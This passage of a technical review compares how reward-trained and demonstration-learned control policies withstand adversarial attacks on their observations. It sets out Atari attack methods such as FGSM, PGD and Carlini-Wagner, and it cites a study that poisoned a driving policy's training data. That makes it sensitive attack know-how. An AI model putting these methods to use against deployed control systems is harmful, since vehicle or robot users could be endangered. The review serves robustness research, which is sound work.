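# Adversarial robustness of policies learned from demonstrations and of policies trained on reward

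## How policies are trained, and what an observation attack does

A control policy is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. In robotics, game playing and automated driving, that function is now usually a neural network, which engineers can train in two broad ways. In deep reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment that gives a numerical reward, and its weights are adjusted to increase that reward. The result is called a reward-trained policy. Engineers can also record an expert doing the task and fit the network to the recordings, either by copying the expert's actions or by first inferring a reward that would explain them. The result is called a demonstration-learned policy.

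Both kinds of policy share a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers. A small, deliberate change to the input, often too faint for a person to notice, can change the network's output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Unlike a classifier's wrong label, a policy's wrong action changes the situation in which it chooses its next action, so one error can lead to others. A policy's adversarial robustness is the extent to which it continues to do its task under such changes. Whether training on reward or on demonstrations makes a difference to robustness is an open question. Few experiments have attacked both kinds of policy side by side, so much of the argument is based on what each training method optimises, and on which data.

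In the Atari 2600 game Pong, for example, the emulator produces colour images of 210 by 160 pixels, sixty a second. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned each image grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels and gave the network the last four frames as a stack. A single frame shows the ball's position but not its velocity, which a network can estimate from several frames, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. One observation is thus a list of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, which experimenters commonly scale to lie between 0 and 1. The action is one joystick move from a small set, which contained between 4 and 18 moves in the seven games that Mnih and colleagues tried.

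### Training on reward

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Pong, the true state is the content of the emulator's memory, which includes the position and direction of the ball, but the agent receives only the stack of frames. The stack represents the state well enough that people usually write $s$ for both, but the two need to be distinguished when somebody tampers with the stack.

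The return from time $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

$$G_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}.$$

In Pong, the agent receives a reward of +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, so the undiscounted total for a game ranges from −21 to +21. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The state-action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity for the best possible policy.

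A deep Q-network (DQN), the method of Mnih and colleagues, estimates $Q^*$. It has one output for each action, and at play time the policy takes the action with the highest output. (The distance between that output and the runner-up is the action margin.) Training relies on the Bellman equation, $Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,]$, which ties the value of an action to the reward it brings and to the value of the best action afterwards. The network's own estimates, computed with slightly older weights $\theta^-$, supply the right-hand side, and gradient descent shrinks the squared difference:

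$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big].$$

A DQN learns from its own play, in which it usually takes the action with the highest current value estimate and sometimes a random one. It stores each transition in a memory of the last million frames and trains on random samples from it, because successive frames are too similar to make good training batches. It therefore learns values for bad moves as well as good ones, and for positions that only a bad player reaches.

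Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. They estimate the gradient

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat A_t\big],$$

where the advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. A positive advantage makes the action more probable next time, a negative one less. An update that is too large can wreck the policy, and several of the variants exist mainly to prevent this. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) caps the distance between the old and new action distributions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, works with the ratio $\rho_t$ of the new probability of an action to the old one and maximises

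$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\kappa, 1+\kappa)\,\hat A_t\big)\big],$$

so that an update gains nothing by pushing the ratio further than $\kappa$ beyond 1 in the profitable direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues averaged 0.82 with $\kappa = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping at all. PPO alternates between playing with the current policy and making several passes over the fresh data. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), another member of the family that turns up often in attack experiments, also learns from small batches of fresh play, with a second network, the critic, to estimate the average from each state.

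### Learning from demonstrations

Suppose now that there is no reward signal, only a set $D$ of recorded games, each a series of pairs $(s,a)$: a stack of frames and the move that a strong player made on it. Behaviour cloning (BC) treats the pairs as labelled examples and minimises

$$L_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\big].$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary image classifier, with joystick moves in place of object names. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, a regression loss can replace it, and some newer forms of cloning represent the expert's actions with a diffusion process or an energy function. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, call BC the most common method of imitation learning. BC's loss does not account for what happens after the action. A cloned policy that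 makes a small mistake can drift into positions that the expert never visited, where it has no training and may make larger mistakes. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, say that BC tends to succeed only with large amounts of data because these errors compound.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same recordings and looks for a reward function under which the expert's play is optimal. In its maximum-entropy form the problem is

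$$\max_{r}\,\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)] - H(\pi),$$

where the expectations are discounted averages over what the expert $\pi_E$ and the learner $\pi$ do, and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the learner's choices. The inner minimisation finds the best policy for a given reward. The outer maximisation picks the reward that most favours the expert over that policy.

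The answer is far from unique. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on an older theorem about reward shaping: for any function $\Phi$ of the state, the altered reward

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

has the same optimal policy as $r$. To see why, add up the extra terms along a game. They come to $[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots$, in which everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$ and a last term that discounting makes negligible, and no action can change the state from which the game began. Let $\Phi$ be high when the paddle is in line with the ball. One reward function for Pong then pays for points alone, another also pays for moving into line and charges for moving out of it, and the best play is the same under both. No quantity of recordings of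 that play could tell an observer which of the two the expert had in mind.

Classical IRL also solves a whole reinforcement-learning problem each time it revises the reward, which is expensive. Ho and Ermon's alternative, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains two networks against each other. A discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner and not from the expert, and the objective is

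$$\min_\pi \Big\{ -\lambda H(\pi) + \max_D \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log D(s,a)\big] \Big) \Big\}.$$

In each round of GAIL, the current policy first acts in the environment to produce state-action pairs. The discriminator then takes a gradient step to better distinguish these pairs from the expert's. Finally, the policy takes a TRPO step that lowers the cost $\log D(s,a)$, which moves it towards pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. If training succeeds, the learner visits the same states and takes the same actions in them as the expert, in the same proportions. The word "adversarial" in GAIL's name refers to the opposition between the two networks, and the method includes no defence against tampering with observations.

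On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size Ho and Ermon tried, while BC never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. On a simpler arm-reaching task, BC needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. The experts in these trials were networks that Ho and Ermon had trained with TRPO on the true reward. Kalra and colleagues likewise took their demonstrations from a PPO agent. Policies learned from demonstrations in this literature therefore often imitate a reward-trained policy rather than a human.

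GAIL yields a policy but no usable reward, because a discriminator at the optimum outputs 0.5 everywhere. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, gets round this by fixing the discriminator's form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a|s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the estimate of the reward and $h$ absorbs shaping terms of the kind just described. AIRL's $D$ is high for the expert's pairs, whereas GAIL's is high for the learner's. The "robust rewards" of the title are robust to changes in the environment's dynamics, which is different from a policy being robust to altered observations.

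Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, dispense with the opposition between networks. Where the actions are discrete, as on Atari, they train one Q-function and obtain both the policy and the reward from it:

$$\pi_Q(a|s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}, \qquad r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a).$$

$V$ is a softened maximum over the actions, so the formula for the reward is in effect the Bellman equation solved for $r$. With a DQN the reward is given and training fits $Q$ to it. IQ-Learn fits $Q$ to the demonstrations, and the reward follows. Its objective is

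$$\max_Q\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)],$$

which raises the implied reward of what the expert did while it holds down the value of the starting positions. The concave function $\phi$ regularises the implied reward.

IQ-Learn has an online version, which mixes the learner's own play with the expert's half and half, and an offline version, which uses the expert's transitions only. With the choice $\phi(x) = x - x^2/4\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, the offline version comes down to minimising

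$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] + \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big)^2\big].$$

Since $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is $\log \pi_Q(a|s)$, the left-hand term is the BC loss. The right-hand term penalises large implied rewards and so, unlike plain cloning, ties the values at each step to those at the next. Garg and colleagues note the similarity to regularised cloning.

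On Atari, the online version with 20 demonstrations reached the expert's level on Space Invaders and came near it on Pong and Breakout after about 300,000 steps. GAIL was still close to random play after a million steps. GAIL, at least in the form tested, is therefore a poor candidate for an attack experiment on these games, because an attack could do little to worsen its play.

The methods also differ in whether the policy acts in the environment while it is learning. This division does not coincide with the division between reward and demonstrations:

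| Method | Source of the learning signal | Does the learner act in the environment during training? |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Reward from the environment | Yes, and it reuses old play |
| PPO, TRPO, A3C | Reward from the environment | Yes, and it learns from fresh play |
| BC | The expert's actions | No |
| GAIL, AIRL | Demonstrations, by way of a discriminator | Yes |
| IQ-Learn, online | Demonstrations, by way of a Q-function | Yes |
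| IQ-Learn, offline | Demonstrations, by way of a Q-function | No |

GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as TRPO had needed to train the experts from reward. A GAIL policy, like a DQN, has therefore been trained on the states that its own mistakes lead to, while a cloned policy has not. Comparing BC with DQN thus varies both the learning signal and the states on which the network was trained.

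### Attacks on the observation

The formal definition of the attack comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, and later work such as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) has taken it over. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) adds one element to an MDP, a set $B(s)$ of permitted observations for each state $s$. An adversary $\nu$ picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from that set, and then

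$$a \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s)), \qquad s' \sim p(\cdot\,|\,s,a).$$

The policy chooses its action from the altered observation, but the environment computes the next state from that action and the true state. In Pong, the attacker changes pixels in the stack of frames the network receives, but not the ball's position in the emulator's memory. The paddle misses the ball because the network chose a move for a slightly different picture. For images, $B(s)$ is normally the set of inputs that differ from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$ in any value, so $\|\nu(s) - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Without such a limit, the attacker could replace the whole screen and the problem would be trivial.

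The adversary's aim is the lowest possible expected return. For a fixed policy the worst-case value $\tilde V$ satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{x \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|x) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big],$$

and Zhang and colleagues prove that repeated application of this equation converges to the right answer. The doctored input $x$ occurs in one place only, inside the policy. All the harm has to pass through a change in the action probabilities, and the same authors accordingly bound the loss in value by how far those probabilities can move within $B(s)$. The worst case also separates this attack from sensor noise, for which one can write down fixed probabilities in advance.

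Good clean performance, meaning performance without an attack, guarantees very little about performance under attack. Zhang and colleagues construct an environment with three states in which the optimal policy earns no reward once an adversary can show it one state in place of another. A policy that acts at random in every state is mediocre without an attack, but it keeps all its reward under attack because it doesn't use the observation.

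The definition excludes two related threats. The first is poisoned demonstrations, which corrupt the training data. Kalra and colleagues gained almost complete control over a cloned driving policy's accelerator by putting a small red patch on 2.3 per cent of the frames. The second is changed dynamics, such as a heavier robot limb, which alter $p$ while the observation stays accurate.

For a network with 28,224 inputs the minimum in the equation above is hard to compute, so attackers let the gradient of a loss guide them. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), is a single step:

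$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack moves every input value by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss $J$. Such small changes can add up to a large one. In a linear function $w^\top x$, they shift the output by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, a sum that grows with the number of inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 28,224 inputs, the output shifts as much as it would if 28 inputs of average weight changed from black to white. According to the 2014 paper, neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to hold, despite their nonlinear parts.

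For a classifier, $J$ compares the output with the correct label $y$, but a policy has no correct label at test time. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, therefore assumed that the policy plays well and used its preferred action $a^*$ as the label. The loss is then $J = -\log \pi(a^*|x)$, and the attack makes $a^*$ less probable. For a cloned policy, this is the training loss with the network's choice in place of the expert's. To compute the attack on a DQN, Huang and colleagues turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, because a DQN's policy only picks the action with the largest Q-value, which gives a gradient of zero for almost every input.

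This loss depends on the policy's action but not on the return. A wrong move in Pong matters little while the ball is heading away, but may lose the point just before the ball arrives. FGSM can therefore show that a policy is vulnerable, but a policy that keeps its score under FGSM might still fail against a better-designed attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual stronger choice. It takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

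$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x,$$

where $\Pi$ moves any value that has strayed back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and inside the valid pixel range. (Many implementations start from a random point near $x$.) *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents FGSM as one step on this same constrained problem. A single step trusts the slope at $x$ to hold all the way out to $\varepsilon$, and where the network curves it may not. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the iterated form, with clipping to the same $\varepsilon$, produces better results than the single step.

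Both formulas call for the network's gradients, and so for its weights. An attack that someone computes on the target policy itself is a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights can train a substitute on the same game, compute the perturbation on the substitute and apply it to the target, which is a transfer attack. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern $\delta$ that the attacker works out in advance, for instance by solving

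$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[J(\theta, s + \delta, y)\big],$$

and then adds to every observation. It requires no computation during the game, and it can come from the target or from a substitute. Since it cannot adapt to the frame, it can do no more harm at a given budget than the best attack that does adapt.

Huang and colleagues were the first to show that such attacks work at test time on reward-trained policies, though Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently reached a similar result and submitted it to the same workshop. Huang and colleagues trained DQN, TRPO and A3C policies on Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command, all with the same network architecture, and attacked them with FGSM. In many cases a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of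 the step between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image. Saving the perturbed frames as 8-bit images would erase changes this small, so an attacker with this budget has to alter the network's inputs after preprocessing. Huang and colleagues also tried a version that concentrates the same total budget on a few pixels. Against a DQN on Pong, the best such perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

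The transfer attacks were somewhat weaker than the white-box attacks when the substitute differed from the target only in its random start, and weaker still when it was also trained with a different algorithm. In most games, though, perturbations from a different algorithm still lowered the return significantly, especially at larger budgets.

The DQN policies were more susceptible than the TRPO and A3C policies, most clearly on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues had given a reason to expect such differences. The training algorithm, and even the random initial weights, affect which states a network sees during training, so two policies for the same game may rely on different features of the screen. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to a cloned policy, whose states all come from the expert. The evidence is modest, with at most three policies for each game and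 algorithm, ten games behind each average, and a one-step attack. All of the policies had also learned from reward, so the experiment does not show whether cloning would have changed the results more than switching from DQN to TRPO did.

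## The view that reward-trained policies resist attacks better

Ezgi Korkmaz has compared reward-trained policies with policies learned from demonstrations, and she concludes that the reward-trained ones are more robust. Her claim covers vanilla-trained policies, meaning those trained without any defence against attack, in tasks with what she calls complex state representations, such as the screen images of Atari games. If she is right, engineers who use demonstrations because a reward is hard to write down will get a policy that is easier to attack.

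### The five workshop entries

Korkmaz presented this work in five workshop contributions in 2022 and 2023, and her claims are broader in some abstracts than in others. *Adversarial Attacks Against Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the broadest claim. It reports that vanilla-trained deep reinforcement learning policies are more robust to "adversarial vectors" than state-of-the-art deep imitation and deep IRL policies. The abstract doesn't specify the games, algorithms, perturbation budget, scores or type of attack. An "adversarial vector" could come from a single gradient step or many, or be one universal perturbation, and these can differ greatly in strength.

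*Spectral Robustness Analysis of Deep Imitation Learning*, which Korkmaz presented at the NeurIPS 2022 Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, makes a narrower claim. She proposes a new method for analysing "spectral robustness", applies it in the Arcade Learning Environment (the standard software for using Atari games as test problems), and finds vanilla-trained reinforcement learning policies more robust than deep IRL policies. Despite the title, she states no result for imitation learning in the narrower sense of copying the expert's actions. She may have tested cloned policies and left them out of the summary, or she may use "imitation learning" loosely enough to include IRL.

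The other three abstracts are nearly identical. Korkmaz presented *The Robustness of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* at a 2022 workshop on agent-based modelling, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* at the same NeurIPS workshop as the spectral study, and *Robustness of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* at a 2023 workshop on preference-based learning. In each she says she compares the non-robust features learned by deep IRL policies with those of vanilla-trained reinforcement learning policies, again on Atari. A non-robust feature is an input pattern that helps the network on clean data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. She doesn't say in the abstracts which kind of policy has more of these features or loses more of its score under attack.

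Two of the five abstracts rank reward-trained policies above IRL policies in robustness, and only one ranks them above imitation policies. None gives a number, so the size of the claimed advantage is unknown.

The abstracts also don't identify the IRL method that did worse. In *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) credits IQ-Learn, by Garg and colleagues, with recent progress towards IRL policies that function on high-dimensional observations. IQ-Learn is therefore a reasonable guess for the method in her experiments, though only a guess. Unlike GAIL, it would at least have produced policies that could play the games.

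### The frequencies of the smallest successful perturbation

Korkmaz explains her measuring tools in full-length papers on reward-trained policies. These papers include no experiments on policies learned from demonstrations, but they show what "spectral" analysis and a comparison of features could involve, and what each could establish if applied to both kinds of policy.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, compared two versions of double DQN, which chooses the next action with one set of weights and evaluates it with another. One version had standard training, and the other used the defence of Zhang and colleagues, which adds a penalty to the training loss when a permitted observation could bring another action's value too close to that of the preferred action.

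The analysis starts with an attack that Carlini and Wagner devised for image classifiers. FGSM fixes the size of the perturbation and tries to do as much damage as it can. The Carlini-Wagner attack fixes the damage, in this case a change of action, and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it:

$$\min_{\hat s}\; \|\hat s - s\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a Q(\hat s,a) \neq \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

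Korkmaz also required every pixel to change by less than 1/255, which is one grey level in an 8-bit image. The difference $\eta = \hat s - s$ is the minimal perturbation.

She then took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of $\eta$. This rewrites an image of $I \times J$ pixels as a sum of wave patterns, each with a whole number of cycles $u$ down the image and $v$ across it. With one common choice of scale, the strength of each pattern is

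$$\mathcal{F}(u,v) = \frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i=0}^{I-1}\sum_{j=0}^{J-1} \eta(i,j)\, e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\,(ui/I + vj/J)},$$

where the upright $\mathrm{i}$ is the imaginary unit. Low frequencies correspond to brightness that changes slowly across the screen, and high frequencies to differences between neighbouring pixels. To reduce the result to one curve, Korkmaz added up the energy of all patterns with the same maximum frequency,

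$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \sum_{\max\{|u|,|v|\}=f} |\mathcal{F}(u,v)|^2,$$

and averaged the curve over the perturbations she had computed.

Two perturbations of an 84 by 84 Pong frame illustrate the curve. If an attacker brightens every pixel by 0.003, all the energy is at $f = 0$. If the attacker instead adds and subtracts 0.003 in a chessboard pattern, all the energy is at $f = 42$, the highest frequency possible in a frame of this size. Both perturbations change every pixel by 0.003, so a budget $\varepsilon$ on the maximum change does not distinguish them. Their total energy is also the same, because with this scaling the sum of $\mathcal{E}(f)$ over all frequencies equals the mean squared change per pixel.

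On RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the minimal perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies for the defended policies than for the vanilla-trained ones. Korkmaz infers that the defended policies may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes.

The same procedure would work on a cloned policy with little alteration. The attack needs a score for each action, and the outputs that a cloned network turns into action probabilities can take the place of the Q-values. Differences in the units of those scores should not matter much either. Let $m(s)$ be the action margin, and suppose that the network is roughly linear near $s$. The shortest perturbation, in ordinary Euclidean length, that brings the margin to zero is then

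$$\eta \approx -\,\frac{m(s)}{\|\nabla m(s)\|^2}\,\nabla m(s), \qquad \|\eta\| \approx \frac{m(s)}{\|\nabla m(s)\|}.$$

Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and its gradient by ten, so $\eta$ does not change. One could therefore compare the spectrum of a cloned policy with that of a DQN, even though the cloned policy outputs log-probabilities and the DQN outputs expected returns.

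Such a comparison would show which perturbation directions easily change each policy's action, but the shape of the spectrum cannot rank the policies by robustness. A policy whose minimal perturbations lie at low frequencies is not necessarily weaker than one whose minimal perturbations lie at high frequencies. The total energy is more informative, since a small total means that a small change was enough to alter the action, but it does not measure how much return is lost. To find one policy "more robust" than another, Korkmaz must have added some measure of damage to the spectrum or used a different method.

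### The pixels on which a decision depends

Korkmaz's other tool in the 2021 paper is a map of feature sensitivity that she calls KMAP. It doesn't involve an attack. For each pixel $(i,j)$ she sets that pixel to zero, leaves the rest of the observation alone, and looks at which action the network now prefers. Writing $Z_{i,j}(s)$ for the observation with the pixel blacked out and $a^*$ for the original choice, she defines

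$$\mathcal{K}(i,j) = Q(s,a^*) - Q\big(s,\; \arg\max_a Q(Z_{i,j}(s),a)\big)$$

and adds up the result over many states. Both values come from the original observation, and only the choice of action comes from the altered one. Suppose a Pong network values "up" at 0.9 and "stay" at 0.7, and that without a certain pixel it would choose "stay". The entry for that pixel is 0.2, the value that the network itself assigns to the difference. If the network would still choose "up", the entry is zero, however much its estimates have moved.

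Some of the maps show sensitivity in odd places. On RoadRunner, the vanilla-trained policy was most sensitive to several rows of pixels in an area the player's character cannot reach. On BankHeist, a sensitive patch coincided with the fuel gauge, which is relevant because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. On Freeway, the policy was sensitive along the path where it plays.

Korkmaz compared maps numerically by dividing the sum of each map's absolute values by the square root of the sum of its squared values. If $k$ pixels matter equally and the rest don't matter, this ratio is $\sqrt{k}$, so its square gives a rough count of the pixels that matter. For an 84 by 84 frame, which has 7,056 pixels, the ratio cannot exceed 84.

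| Game | Ratio, vanilla-trained | Ratio, with defence | Equivalent number of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 2,887 against 419 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 1,475 against 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1,099 against 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2.0 | 2,480 against 4 |

(The pixel counts are the squares of Korkmaz's ratios before rounding.)

The defended policies depended on far fewer pixels in every game, but that does not necessarily make them safer. An attacker who can repaint only a handful of pixels would prefer the Pong policy that depends on four. If the attacker can instead change every pixel slightly, a policy that depends a little on each of 2,480 would be the better target, because small effects in the same direction add up. A ratio for an IRL policy would be just as ambiguous. This ambiguity may be why Korkmaz could compare non-robust features in three abstracts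 without stating which policy was more robust.

Blacking out a pixel is also a much larger change than the attacks allow. It can move an input value across its full range, from 1 to 0, which is 255 times the bound in the Fourier experiment. KMAP therefore measures which parts of the picture the network relies on, but not whether a tiny perturbation could exploit that reliance.

Unlike the Fourier analysis, KMAP depends on what the network's outputs mean. In a DQN, $Q$ estimates future reward, so $\mathcal{K}$ is the network's estimate of the points lost. A cloned policy has no such estimate. Replacing $Q$ with $\log \pi$ would give the loss in log-probability, which measures how unlike the expert the new action is but not how much reward it loses. An IQ-Learn policy does have a Q-function, but its values are in units of a reward inferred from demonstrations. One solution would be to let each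 policy choose its own actions and value them all with a single reference Q-function.

Korkmaz also tried a version called HMAP, which replaces the drop in value with the cross-entropy between the action probabilities before and after the pixel disappears:

$$\mathcal{H}(i,j) = -\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,\log \pi(Z_{i,j}(s),a).$$

HMAP needs only action probabilities, so it would suit cloned and reward-trained policies equally well. However, its ratios lay between 83.9 and 84.0 for both policies in all four games, almost exactly what a completely flat map would give. Judging by the formula, this is because cross-entropy adds the divergence between the two sets of probabilities to the uncertainty in the original set. That uncertainty is the same for every pixel, and it is much larger than the divergence when one pixel hardly changes the probabilities. Korkmaz found KMAP the better guide to sensitivity.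 Using the divergence alone might make HMAP suitable for comparing training methods, but she did not report that variant.

### The strength of the evidence

Neither tool measures lost return, which is what a ranking of policies most needs. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, does measure it, again for reward-trained policies only. She defines the impact of a perturbation as

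$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{C - P}{C - M},$$

where $C$ is the policy's score without the perturbation, $P$ is its score with it, and $M$ is the lowest score possible in the game. An impact of 0 means that the policy lost nothing, and an impact of 1 that it lost everything it could. She sets these losses beside the spectra of the altered frames: the Carlini-Wagner attack raises the high frequencies, for example, while compression artefacts lower them. A study of this design could rank a DQN and an IRL policy band by band, and the spectral workshop study may have done something like it.

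The vanilla-trained policies' losses are striking given the claim that such policies are the robust ones. Averaged over ten runs, the Carlini-Wagner attack on the double DQN had an impact of 0.995 on Pong, 0.982 on BankHeist and 0.928 on Riverraid. The policy kept a substantial part of its score only on TimePilot (impact 0.567) and JamesBond (0.451). Cruder changes that Korkmaz chose without access to the policy were about as harmful. Moving the BankHeist picture by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985.

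"More robust" in the workshop abstracts can therefore mean only that one policy does less badly than another, and an attack of this strength would make the difference hard to see. On Pong, the attack's impact on an IRL policy could exceed its impact on the double DQN by at most 0.005. A gap between the two training methods could show on that game only under weaker attacks, so Korkmaz's attack budget matters a great deal, but the abstracts do not give it.

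How policies rank on robustness can also depend on the type of perturbation. In the same 2023 paper, Korkmaz reports that policies trained to withstand small pixel changes were often more vulnerable than vanilla-trained ones to changes in brightness, contrast or rotation. The abstract with the broadest claim describes the perturbations its ranking covers only as "adversarial vectors".

It would also help to know which algorithm trained the more robust policy in Korkmaz's workshop experiments. In both full papers, the vanilla-trained policy is a double DQN. Huang and colleagues found ordinary DQN policies more susceptible to attack than TRPO and A3C policies on several games. If Korkmaz also used a double DQN in the workshop experiments, the demonstration-learned policies were less robust than a policy from what may be the least robust family of reward-trained policies, which would make her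 result more impressive. If she used A3C, the gap might be no wider than the one between A3C and DQN, and the use of demonstrations might have little to do with it.

The five entries should not count as five separate pieces of evidence, because they have one author, three share an abstract, and all five may draw on the same trained networks. Workshops usually review submissions more lightly than the main conferences, and they often accept work in progress. Four of the abstracts mention Atari and the fifth mentions no environment, so they don't support extending the claim to robot arms or driving.

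Korkmaz's later publications add little. A footnote in her 2023 paper refers readers to two of the workshop entries for "robustness problems in inverse deep reinforcement learning" but does not describe the results. Her 2024 survey has separate sections on adversarial perturbations and IRL, but neither repeats the comparison. None of the five entries is among the ten works that Korkmaz (2026) lists in *Reinforcement Learning Security and Safety*, an overview of her research, though this may mean little because the list consists of papers and a tutorial from major conferences. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment or published a rebuttal, and either would be hard without the algorithms, budgets and scores.

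## The view that the form of the policy matters more than the training signal

Korkmaz attributes the difference she reports to the training method. Vulnerability might instead depend mainly on the form of the policy, meaning the network's architecture, the procedure that turns its output into an action, and the number of actions the policy takes before its next observation. Most of the support for this view comes from two studies that tested only policies learned from demonstrations. These studies can show how much vulnerability varies among such policies, but not whether form matters more than the choice between reward and demonstrations. If vulnerability varies widely among these policies, a gap between one cloned policy and one DQN may have little to do with the demonstrations.

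The form of the policy cannot explain every gap in robustness between policies learned from demonstrations and policies trained on reward. An IQ-Learn policy for Atari can use the same network as a DQN and, like a DQN, choose its actions by comparing Q-values. If Korkmaz compared those two with matching networks, the gap she found must have some other cause.

### Three trajectory predictors at real crossings

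Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, trained three networks on recordings of human-scale traffic at intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. Each network takes 97 numbers as input and predicts the car's movement over the next 20 time steps. Four of the numbers describe the car's own motion, three describe its position relative to the lane, and eighty describe the ten nearest road users, with eight numbers for each. The last ten are a mask that shows whether each slot holds a real road user (1) or is empty (0).

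The first network is a cloned multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers. The second is a cloned Transformer, which groups the same 97 numbers into tokens, one for each road user and a few for the rest, and learns which tokens to relate to each other. The third has the MLP's architecture but also trains against a discriminator, in the style of GAIL, and Mohan and colleagues label it IRL. The MLP therefore differs from the Transformer in architecture and from the GAIL-style policy in training.

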